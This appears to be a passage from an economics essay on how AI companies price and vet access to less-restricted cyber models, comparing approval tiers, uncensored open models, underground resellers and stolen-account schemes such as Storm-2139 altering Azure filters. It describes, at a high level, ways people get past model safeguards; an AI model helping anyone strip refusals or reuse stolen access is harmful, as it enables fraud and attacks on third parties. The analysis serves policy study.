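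These differences affect who would want each offer. At OpenAI and Microsoft, a security tester who mainly wants fewer refusals has little reason to fine-tune if the checks work, and OpenAI handles requests for less-restricted variants through a separate approval programme. On Tinker, the tester could train a model to refuse less, or start from one of the listed raw pretrained models, which probably refuse little because they were never trained to be assistants. Someone intending misuse could do the same for a few dollars. However, Tinker requires accurate account details and a means of payment, which may bother someone planning a crime more than the price does.

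## Who is given models with fewer safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic both supply ready-made model variants with fewer restrictions, and Microsoft sometimes lets a customer switch off its filters. Customers who want fewer refusals therefore don't have to fine-tune a model and hope that its safeguards weaken. Payment alone is rarely enough to get this access. Customers are asked to apply, and the companies check who they are and what they want to do.

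A seller can screen customers by group, as the museum does with student cards. It can also judge each application individually and turn down people who seem to qualify. Most access programmes for AI models do both. A rule limits who may apply, and a reviewer decides which applicants get access.

### OpenAI's trusted defenders

OpenAI started its approval programme for security work in February 2026. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presented the programme as a pilot, alongside a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. In April, it added more levels, with stricter verification for the more powerful ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), users approved for the top level got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions on sensitive security tasks.

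By May, OpenAI offered three levels: default GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with looser filters, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Vetted defenders used the version with looser filters for work such as analysing malware or checking that a patch fixes a flaw. OpenAI reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for a small group responsible for critical infrastructure, who could use it for penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). The launch partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*.

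OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, so the top level's main advantage over the middle one was fewer refusals. Requesting the top level was therefore a clear sign that an applicant wanted fewer safeguards, unlike buying a fine-tuning tier. OpenAI advised most teams to start at the middle level and consider the top one only if they still met refusals in authorised work.

OpenAI says it aims to know who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. From 1 June, it also required individuals using the most permissive models to turn on a setting that protects their accounts against phishing. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login system had such protection. Without a rule like this, a criminal could avoid the identity check by stealing the account of someone who had passed it.

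Approved organisations may use the access only for internal security work, and OpenAI forbids them to extend it to outside customers or build it into a product. Sellers who charge different groups different prices usually need a similar rule, because students who could resell their discounted museum tickets would undercut the full price. Reselling OpenAI's access would instead let customers use the model without being vetted.

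In August, OpenAI updated the permissive model again, introducing GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders, many of whom had faced high refusal rates on leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI also expanded Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders, which has a Blue and a Red tier, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In security, a blue team defends a system and a red team plays the attacker.

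Approved users do not always get access immediately. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, could produce working exploits for previously unknown flaws. When OpenAI released Astra, it blocked advanced tasks such as writing exploits. Trusted Daybreak users were to get access to more complex work later, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

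OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber in November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as an Astra model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* promotes it as better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so applicants may now want it as much for its ability as for its permissiveness.

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set. A professional tester might well pay extra for that safeguard, because testing systems that a client has not authorized could be a crime. The safeguard offers less protection against an approved user who lies about the scope.

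### Anthropic's Mythos

In April 2026, about 40 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely. By November, a freelance bug hunter with an ordinary paid subscription could apply for access to its successor, Mythos 5.2.

On 6 October, Anthropic replaced a single level of access, which had covered only certain Opus and Sonnet models, with three tiers that all include Mythos (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anthropic's public models, including Fable, have cyber safeguards that "block most cyber work", so many professionals have a reason to apply to the program. The table is based on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

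| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Plans | Any paid plan | Enterprise or pay-per-token | Enterprise or pay-per-token |
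| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All applicants for Defense Access describe their security work and accept the programme's terms. Individuals also need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and must confirm that they have basic protections against stolen logins.

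Red Team Access requires much more. An in-house team must prove that its organisation runs a serious security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme at least a year old. It must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs some evidence of skill, such as professional certifications. Its members must work on devices the organisation controls, and the organisation must run background checks. Applicants with all the listed evidence may still not get approval.

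These rules make access difficult for the security tester from earlier sections if that tester works alone. Individuals cannot apply for Red Team Access, the tier that covers penetration testing. The tester could register a firm, but the firm would need something like an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Without one, it would need to be at least a year old and have at least two certified testers. A tester working alone could not buy a permissive model at any price, even if they valued it more than anyone at a large bank does.

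Testers also need separate approval to use Claude in work for clients. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff use Claude and give the client only finished, reviewed results. It does not yet accept applications for products that would let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves. Like OpenAI's ban on resale, these rules stop an approved customer from passing access on to people Anthropic has not checked.

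In all three tiers, Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent. Approved users may still have some requests refused by mistake. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so biologists who want looser limits in their own field have to apply to the separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

Anthropic can distinguish a biologist from a penetration tester by relaxing safeguards one field at a time, so neither gets permissions meant for the other. With a single ranked set of tiers, both might buy the same top version.

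Approved customers must normally let Anthropic retain their data, as Fable's users do, although organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### What the less-restricted version costs

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same token prices, which counts against the price-discrimination reading. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that both 5.1 versions also cost the same, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic charged the same for the original Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. At the 5.2 prices of $8 and $40, a tester who uses 50 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens in a month would pay $600 for either model, or $1,200 in fast mode.

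Subscribers also get the same terms for Mythos and Fable. On the Pro plan, both models are available only with usage credits, which cost extra. On the more expensive Max and Ultra plans, customers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on the two models combined. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page called the verification programme "free".

For approved customers, the programme also loosens the safeguards on Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token as the most expensive model, Mythos 5.2. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% without safeguards, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 89.6% for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

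The equal prices are stronger evidence because a surcharge would probably work. Fable's safeguards seem to meet McAfee's condition for profitable damage. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so researchers whose work resembles that test would gain little by switching, while a penetration tester, whose requests Fable mostly blocks, would gain a great deal. Anthropic has already identified the testers, so it could charge them more without changing anyone else's price.

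Anthropic therefore appears to be giving up revenue, though it might have commercial reasons for doing so. Customers who get fewer refusals may use more tokens, and a surcharge could lead security companies to switch to OpenAI.

Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much as Mythos 5. But Mythos Preview had no public counterpart with stricter safeguards, so one cannot tell from its price whether customers were paying for fewer safeguards or for the most capable model available.

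Some defenders pay less than the usual price. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion for subsidised access to its cyber models, training, technical support and partnerships, to help protect essential services. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offered $35 million in credits for open-source security work. Such discounts are weaker evidence than equal list prices, because a company can subsidise some customers while charging others a premium.

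Applying can be costly even when the programme is free, because a company may have to buy devices, change its login system, run background checks and collect certificates. These costs discourage applicants with only a mild interest, such as the law firm, but bring Anthropic no revenue. They also favour large security companies, which probably meet most of the conditions already, over small firms that would have to start from nothing.

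Customers could buy one form of access to Mythos. From August 2026, those on Claude Enterprise plans could run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans their code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. Buying a plan is a form of self-selection, but these customers got a single-purpose tool rather than a model that would answer any security question. A ransomware gang with such a plan might still use the tool, for example, to look for flaws in open-source software that its victims run.

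### Microsoft's managed customers

All customers who use the AI models Microsoft sells through Azure can choose how severe harmful content must be before the filters act, but they need approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. Microsoft accepts requests only from customers who are managed by one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme, and it sets further requirements for them. The same restriction applies to customers who want to change abuse monitoring.

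Microsoft does not publish a price for turning the filters off, but how much a customer spends probably affects whether it can apply. Companies generally assign account teams to customers who spend a lot or seem likely to. A hospital group with a large Azure bill may therefore be able to apply when a new security firm that would gain more from unfiltered answers cannot. The hospital group could be spending almost all of that money on storage and databases, so its bill is weak evidence of how much it would pay for fewer safeguards.

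This makes Microsoft's route a mixed case. Spending can help a customer qualify for consideration, but Microsoft also reviews each request, so spending doesn't guarantee approval. If a large enough bill did, the route would work like a menu with a very expensive top version.

Microsoft refuses some requests. In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected* (nonplasmic, 2025), a customer complained in January 2025 that the filters were too strict and that Microsoft had rejected a request to remove them. A volunteer moderator suggested applying again with more detail about the intended use. The post does not give Microsoft's reason, and a single case cannot show how often it refuses.

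Abuse monitoring matters as much as filters. OpenAI and Anthropic generally monitor approved users at least as closely as everyone else, whereas Microsoft's eligible customers can ask for both less monitoring and weaker filters. That combination would especially attract someone planning a crime. Microsoft considers the combination only for customers that it already works with closely or that belong to a recognised programme, and it may apply stricter criteria for turning off monitoring on some advanced models.

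### When the government chose the customers

For a short time in June 2026, the US government decided who could use two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within days of their launch early that month, it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both offline. A rule based on nationality sorts customers by group, which works only if the seller knows each customer's nationality. Anthropic's decision to withdraw the models suggests that it had no quick way to find out.

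On 26 June, OpenAI said it would limit GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI did not name the customers, who numbered roughly 20, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government would let it supply Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

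OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol stronger safeguards than before because it was more capable, and planned to release it more widely within weeks. The list of approved customers therefore determined who got a more capable model early, not a less restricted one. Everyone else had to wait, however much they were willing to pay. With Mythos 5, the government was also deciding who could use a model with fewer safeguards.

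Anthropic was able to bring back Mythos before Fable, even though it had presented Fable as the safer version. This order makes sense if the government trusted a short list of known users more than it trusted Fable's filters. Many security experts thought Fable should not have been blocked at all. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis by Amazon and found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

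OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing "company by company" without a law, a process or oversight. A company missing from the government's list had no published criteria to meet. For its later programme, Anthropic does publish what evidence it wants from testing firms, and a firm that fails can reapply after seven days.

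The restrictions on public models did not last. Anthropic restored Fable 5, and by November it was selling Fable 5.2 on all its main paid plans. The government still helps review every application for Specialized Access, the highest tier of Anthropic's cyber programme.

Companies also choose early customers themselves. In October 2026, Google first offered Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders through a programme called Fairwind. Most developers who wanted a Gemini 4 model had to use Gemini 4 Argon instead. This was also a decision about who got a capable model early, and it does not by itself mean that the defenders got one with fewer safeguards.

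### Price, group or individual approval

Case-by-case approval is the most common way to grant less-restricted access. It is the main method for six of the ten routes in the table and the final step in a seventh.

| Route | Main way of sorting customers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's looser filters for vetted defenders | Case-by-case approval |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber and its successors | Case-by-case approval |
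| Anthropic's Defense Access | Observable group: verified people who do security work |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Case-by-case approval, with published evidence requirements |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Case-by-case approval, with the US government |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Case-by-case approval |
| Mythos 5 inside Claude Security | Self-selection by price: comes with an Enterprise plan |
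| Microsoft's filter thresholds | None: open to every customer |
| Microsoft's filters or monitoring turned off | Observable group, then case-by-case approval |
| Mythos 5 in late June 2026 | Case-by-case approval by the US government |

Defense Access is a borderline case. Anthropic reviews each application, but a two-day target leaves little time for close investigation, and the main requirements are a verified identity and a description of the applicant's work. This process is closer to showing a student card than to the scrutiny a red team faces. Applicants for a higher tier who qualify for Defense Access get it while the review continues.

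Self-selection still affects who applies. Mythos costs the same as Fable and is the same underlying model, so the main reason to go through Anthropic's checks is to get fewer refusals. Almost all applicants therefore probably want fewer safeguards. That share would be much lower in a fine-tuning tier, where many customers, like the law firm, want only the customisation.

The pool may also include people who intend misuse, and equal prices would not deter them. Anthropic has to rely on its checks to keep them out and on monitoring to catch those who get through. A gang that can pay for Fable can also pay for Mythos, but to get the more permissive tiers it would have to pass as an established security team.

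## Where people who want fewer safeguards go instead

A ransomware gang that cannot get into an approval programme can still download a free model that refuses few requests, subscribe to an illicit service or use someone else's account. Most of the menu theory so far leaves out these alternatives by giving every buyer who declines the provider's offers a payoff of zero. If the alternatives are best for the people who most want fewer safeguards, those people may never become a provider's customers.

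### When the keenest buyers have the best substitute

In Mussa and Rosen's model, a buyer of type θ takes part if θq − p is at least zero. If the buyer's outside option is worth r(θ) instead, the participation constraint becomes

θq − p ≥ r(θ)

If a free substitute gives everyone the same quality s, then r(θ) = θs, and buying the paid version adds θ(q − s) − p. This gain rises with θ as long as the paid version is better (q > s), so the keenest users are still the most likely to buy. That order changes only if the value of the outside option rises faster with θ than the value of the paid version, which could happen if keen users are also better at finding and running the substitute.

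For example, suppose a seller offers one version with q = 1 at a price of 0.75, types run from 0 to 4, and the outside option is worth θ²/4. The paid version then adds θ − θ²/4 before its price, which is at least 0.75 only for types between 1 and 3. Types above 3 want the feature most, but they don't buy it, and neither do types below 1, who want it least. Type 4 values the feature at 4 but already gets 4 from the free outside option. If the seller cut the price to 0.4375, types from 0.5 to 3.5 would buy.

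*Countervailing Incentives in Agency Problems* (Lewis and Sappington, 1989) studies contracts with a firm that privately knows its costs, but its logic also applies to buyers. A buyer usually gains by understating how much a product is worth to them, to get a lower price. If buyers who value the product more also have better alternatives, a buyer has a reason to overstate its value too, because the seller then has to beat a better alternative. These incentives can offset each other for buyers with intermediate valuations, and the seller may do best to offer a range of those buyers the same terms.

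Jullien (2000), in *Participation Constraints in Adverse Selection Models*, analysed the problem for a general outside option. The virtual value becomes

θ − (γ(θ) − F(θ))/f(θ)

where γ(θ) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the pressure to stop buyers leaving comes from types at or below θ. In Mussa and Rosen's model all of it comes from the bottom, so γ is 1 for everyone the seller serves and the formula is the familiar one. If all of it comes from the top, γ is 0 for everyone below, and their virtual value is higher than θ. The seller then gives them more than the efficient quality. Normally, better quality for one type forces the seller to leave more surplus to the types above, but here it has to leave them that surplus anyway to keep them.

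### A free model in the invented market

In the invented market of 1,000 users, menu C offered customisation for 80 and both features for 90. Thirty professionals and two users inclined to misuse, who had ample money, bought both. Suppose a new free model gives each user a share k of the value they place on fewer safeguards, and the professionals' employers bar them from using it.

The two well-funded users value both features at 210, so menu C leaves them a surplus of 120. The free model would give them a surplus of 200 × k, so they stay with the provider only while k is at most 0.6. Just above 0.6, the provider would earn more by lowering the price slightly to keep them. From about 0.63, it earns more by letting them leave, because the professionals would get the lower price too. The professionals value fewer safeguards at only 70, about a third as much as the well-funded users do, but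 they keep buying because they have no alternative.

At k = 0.7, only professionals buy both features, the provider has no misuse-minded customers, and revenue is 180 lower than before. The two misuse-minded users who left each get 140 from the free model, compared with 120 under menu C, and the 60 whom the price had kept out now get most of what they wanted for free. A provider can therefore have only legitimate customers while misuse continues elsewhere, or even grows.

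Without the employers' ban, even a poor free model would draw the professionals away from menu C, because they pay 90 for features worth exactly 90 to them. At k = 0.3 they would then pay at most 69 for both features, less than the firms pay for customisation alone. If the provider cut the price that far, the firms would switch to the cheaper package and revenue would be 9,108. The provider would earn more from a version of menu B, with customisation priced at 80 and fewer safeguards alone at 17.50.

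| Free model's share of the value (k) | Can professionals use it? | Best of the three menus, with prices adjusted | Revenue | Buyers of fewer safeguards | Misuse-minded users among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No such model | C | 10,880 | 32 | 2 |
| 0.3 | No | C | 10,880 | 32 | 2 |
| 0.7 | No | C | 10,700 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Yes | B | 9,610 | 92 | 62 |

A free model can draw misuse-minded users away from a provider or lead the provider to sell to all of these users, depending on whether honest professionals can use the free model too. That probably varies in practice. A bank has good reasons to keep a model of uncertain origin off its network, while a freelance tester can install whatever they like.

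### Counting models without safeguards

Many free models that refuse little are available, but the published totals need careful reading. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted 11,598 such models on a large public hosting site. Testing every model on the site would have taken too long, so they gathered 17,104 candidates, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored", and mapped which models and datasets each one came from. They trained a classifier on 2,436 models whose status they knew and used it to judge the rest from their descriptions and ancestry. To check the classifier, they sent 55 harmful requests to 84 of the models it had flagged and to 22 ordinary models. The flagged models answered 69% of the requests, and the ordinary ones answered 23%.

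In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the research company 10a Labs found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards. A repository is a published folder of files, which may hold a new model, a copy of an existing one or just training data.

| | Lin, Li and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Models without effective safeguards, including some that never had any | Repositories linked to deliberate removal of safeguards |
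| Period | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Total | 11,598 | 12,360 |
| Compressed copies in the total | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Datasets in the total | None | 178 |
| How they classified them | Classifier trained on labelled examples, with a sample tested | One pass by GPT-5, with no human check |

The second total is 762 higher, but the difference doesn't measure growth, because the two teams counted different things over different periods. Most of each total is compressed copies of existing models, shrunk to run on cheaper hardware. Without copies and datasets, the totals fall to 2,951 and 4,018. The monthly figures from 10a Labs are a better guide to growth. Producers published about 89 original models a month until November 2025, and about 338 a month after a new tool automated most of the work.

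Download figures are even harder to interpret. The models that Lin, Li and colleagues found were downloaded about 179 million times, an average of 15,461 each, but the ten most popular accounted for nearly half of the total. The most popular, with almost 20 million downloads, was an ordinary base model released without moderation rather than one modified to remove safeguards, and most people who downloaded it may never have thought about refusals. The number of downloads also differs from the number of users, because a company's servers may fetch the same files every time they restart, and one download can serve thousands of people through an app.

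The labels on these models suggest that demand for fewer safeguards extends well beyond hacking. Lin, Li and colleagues found 3,446 models advertised for adult role-play and 413 for offensive cybersecurity, though one model could carry several labels. Making a cybersecurity approval programme easier to join would not help someone who wants erotic fiction.

Estimates of how many applications built on such models are malicious vary widely. 10a Labs classified 25% of 1,643 published software projects as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Lin, Li and colleagues had two people review 229 projects and judged 14 (6%) to be designed for malicious services. All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling, including one that imitated Hitler, and none was for hacking. The difference is probably due more to how the studies defined "malicious" than to any change between them, and neither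 figure measures how many people use the projects.

Withdrawing these models would be difficult. Three accounts made about half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, so removing those accounts would slow the supply of new ones. But one of the three, which had made 936 copies, disappeared from the hosting site after 10a Labs had collected its data, and copies of its models were still available, so anyone designing a menu of access tiers should treat the free alternative as permanent.

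### How close a substitute they are

The 0.6 threshold concerns the quality of the free models, not their number, and most of them could be weak. Of the repositories that 10a Labs found, 41% involve models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a good laptop. Such models are good enough for many frauds, but a gang looking for unknown flaws in a bank's software would want something much stronger.

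*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones and that the gap is shrinking. In 2026 Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5, an open Chinese model, with leading models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released one to two months earlier. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

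The value of k varies with the job. It may be close to 1 for a fraudster who wants persuasive emails and well below 0.6 for a team that hunts for new vulnerabilities. If so, free models attract the less demanding offenders, and only the most ambitious still have a reason to seek a leading provider's less-restricted variant. A test score does not translate directly into k, though. A model that finds 80% as many flaws as a leading one might be worth nearly as much to an attacker who needs only one flaw, or almost nothing to an attacker whose target has fixed the easy ones.

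Someone who runs a free model on their own computer also leaves no name, payment or record of requests with a provider, an advantage that ability tests don't measure. For a criminal who cares a lot about this, k could be greater than 1.

The tools attackers use are consistent with a fairly high k for ordinary cybercrime. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in an assessment of the period to 2027 that most threat groups would almost certainly use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. In November 2026, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using automated hacking software designed for testing defences. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the falling cost of such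 attacks to this software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

The agency also said none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. Attackers who exploit old weaknesses may have little need for a permissive version of a leading model. However, the agency sees the attacks that organisations notice and report, and it said this software is easy to detect. A more skilled group with better access might not appear in its figures.

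### What illicit services charge

Some people pay for fewer safeguards even though free models exist, because running one themselves takes some skill and equipment. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of criminal services, though it is now dated. It covers nine underground markets and forums from November 2022 to October 2023, and found 14 services that offered help with malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. Prices ranged from $5 to $199 a month.

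*Malla* reports that services built on fine-tuned models often cost more than those that tricked a public model into complying. That would fit the theory, since a customised model costs more to make and perhaps works better. But the pattern is weak. One service that tricked a public model charged $90 a month, while of two that used models without safeguards, one charged a flat $10 and the other $0.78 for 50 messages. There were few services, and the researchers could not identify the underlying model for several of them, so the prices don't establish a premium for customisation.

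The researchers paid three of the services and never received access, and other customers complained on forums that they had been cheated. Criminals cannot easily recover such losses by complaining to a regulator or a bank, so a service that works effectively costs more than its advertised price. Even so, one seller took in $28,325 in less than two months in 2023.

By 2025, people on these forums were also helping one another do without such sellers. Lin, Li and colleagues found 32 forum listings that mentioned models without safeguards. About three-fifths promoted applications, and in the rest, experienced users explained how to set up a free alternative. Because free alternatives exist, a seller in this market can charge for convenience but not much for the lack of safeguards.

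Openly sold products follow a similar pattern. 10a Labs described a company that sells an uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens, a fortieth of the price of Mythos 5.2. The cheaper model is far less capable, so the price gap doesn't show what fewer refusals cost on their own, but it does show that a model with fewer refusals can cost very little. One erotic role-play app had three membership tiers, from $19.99 to $99.99 a month, according to Lin, Li and colleagues. The higher tiers added voice calls and more powerful models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, but those models didn't necessarily refuse less.

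More recently, criminals have offered access to the leading models themselves. In 2026 Google's chief threat analyst told the Financial Times that underground sellers were discounting models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by up to 97%, according to Long's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promised a free replacement if the provider banned the account.

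### Stolen and resold access

A menu sorts people only if they have to pay its prices. Suppose that in the invented market a thief broke into customers' accounts and resold menu C's package of both features for 2.70, a 97% discount on the original price of 90. All 60 misuse-minded users with little money, whom the original price had kept out, would buy it because they value fewer safeguards at 25. The provider might not notice from its revenue, because it would bill the account owners for whatever the thief's customers used.

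Account theft has cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that charges can reach $100,000 within minutes. Criminals use stolen accounts for their own work and to supply proxy services, which pass on other people's requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, describes an automated hacking tool for sale on criminal forums that runs on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. Buyers of the tool therefore use the model at the key owners' expense.

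Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 shows how such a business can work. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a US federal court in December 2024 and in 2025 named four of them, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, the group collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's own Azure OpenAI Service. The group then changed what the services would do and resold access, with instructions for making harmful content. The buyers mostly wanted sexual images, often of celebrities.

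Microsoft divides the network into creators who developed the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. Providers often sold "varying tiers of service and payment", so they were practising second-degree price discrimination themselves, on a product other people were paying for. An anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one of the providers' proxies had more than 3,500 users. Suspected members were blaming one another at the time, so the number may not be reliable.

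Stealing or buying an ordinary account does not by itself remove refusals. The model's training and the provider's filters still apply unless the thief also finds a way around them, as Storm-2139 allegedly did. The buyer gets a capable model at a low price, under someone else's name. A free model without safeguards rarely refuses requests but is less capable. A thief could get both high capability and few refusals by taking over an account approved for a less-restricted variant.

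Many people who buy from resellers aren't looking for fewer safeguards. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, whose makers ban their use in China. The resellers take payment in yuan and forward each request through accounts registered abroad. A programmer in Beijing might buy from them just to write code. The size of the resale market therefore doesn't measure misuse, but resale does make providers lose track of who their users are, whether they are programmers or criminals.

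### The accounts that offenders used

In the known cases, people seeking to misuse models mostly used routes other than buying customisable tiers. Storm-2139 used legitimate customers' accounts. The Beijing resellers use accounts registered in other countries. A state-sponsored group turned Claude Code into an autonomous attack platform, according to Anthropic misuse reports reviewed by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya. Anthropic sells Claude Code, a coding tool, to ordinary paying customers, who need neither approval nor a fine-tuned model to use it.

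None of these offenders is known to have bought fine-tuning to weaken a model's refusals, or to have passed an approval programme's checks. But a few prominent cases can't show how common either is. According to Long, Anthropic's latest quarterly report identified people in more than 20 countries who had tried to use Claude maliciously, but their locations don't indicate which tier they chose.

Providers also can't report misuse they don't detect. Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other companies to avoid monitoring. These gaps can distort trends as well as totals. In Anthropic's data, the use of Claude to improve phishing emails fell by 8.6%. The firm took this as a sign that attackers had moved on to more serious work, but some phishers may instead have moved to free models, which write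 such emails well enough.

The same problem would distort any comparison between tiers. If a provider had 100 offenders on its standard plan and 100 on a customisable tier, and its monitoring caught 80% of the first group but only 20% of the second, it would report 80 and 20. Readers might conclude that customisation attracted few offenders. Customers who download a model they have fine-tuned and run it on their own computers would hardly appear at all.

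## Why a seller would check identity instead of relying on price

In all the menus so far, a sale to a criminal was as profitable as a sale to anyone else at the same price. If misuse costs the provider money, or the people who run it care about the victims, the provider has a reason to find out who is buying as well as how much they will pay.

### When the cost depends on the buyer

In a selection market, the cost of serving a buyer depends on the buyer's type. Insurance is the standard example. Rothschild and Stiglitz's *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976) analysed competing insurers whose customers know their own accident risk while the insurers do not.

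Suppose an accident costs 100 and happens to one in ten careful drivers and three in ten careless ones. Full cover then costs an insurer 10 per careful driver and 30 per careless one. A single policy for both groups cannot last, because a rival can offer slightly less cover at a lower price and attract only the careful drivers. In the one arrangement that might last, careless drivers buy full cover for 30, and careful drivers buy a cheap policy with too little cover to attract careless ones. If drivers have an income of 200 and their satisfaction is the square root of their income, careful drivers can insure only about 13 of the 100 they could lose. The careless drivers gain nothing from this, since they would pay 30 for full cover anyway. When there are few careless drivers, even this arrangement can fail, because a rival could profitably offer everyone a better policy.

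The safeguards on a standard AI model are like the limited insurance policy that careful drivers accept. Honest customers put up with the safeguards because the seller cannot distinguish these customers from people whose use would be costly.

The people who want the most insurance are often the most expensive to insure, which economists call adverse selection. However, *Selection in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2011) reports that later research found it in some insurance markets but not others. In a few, selection was "advantageous", meaning the keenest buyers were cheaper to insure.

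The invented market of 1,000 users has both kinds. If the seller offers fewer safeguards alone, raising the price from 25 to 70 cuts the misuse-minded share of buyers from 67% to 6%. But at prices above 70 and up to 200, the professionals leave too, and every remaining buyer is misuse-minded.

### How much harm justifies a check

Suppose each buyer of the permissive tier who intends to misuse it costs the seller h. Menu C offers customisation for 80 and both features for 90. It has two such buyers, so the seller earns 10,880 − 2h.

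Now suppose the seller can check applicants for free, and the check passes 90% of professionals and 10% of misuse-minded users. On average, 27 professionals and 0.2 misuse-minded users buy both features. The seller's third choice is to withdraw the permissive tier and sell only customisation.

| Policy | Professionals served | Misuse-minded users served | Profit | Best of the three when h is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
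| Price alone | 30 | 2 | 10,880 − 2h | below 240 |
| Price and check | 27 | 0.2 | 10,448 − 0.2h | 240 to 12,240 |
| Customisation only | 0 | 0 | 8,000 | above 12,240 |

The identity check costs the seller 432 in lost sales, mostly to the three professionals it wrongly rejects, and removes an average of 1.8 misuse-minded buyers. It is worth that loss if each misuse-minded buyer would cost the seller at least 240. If each would cost 12,240, the average of 0.2 who still get through would cost as much as the whole tier brings in.

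If the check passes a share a of professionals and a share m of misuse-minded users, the two thresholds are

90 + 1,350(1 − a)/(1 − m) and 90 + 1,350a/m

Wrongly rejecting professionals mainly raises the first threshold, and wrongly passing users who intend misuse mainly lowers the second. A check that passes both groups at the same rate puts both thresholds at 1,440, so it is not worth using at any level of harm.

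| Check | Check when h exceeds | Withdraw the tier when h exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Free, passes 90% of professionals and 10% of misuse-minded users | 240 | 12,240 |
| Same accuracy, but costs the seller 10 per applicant | 418 | 10,640 |
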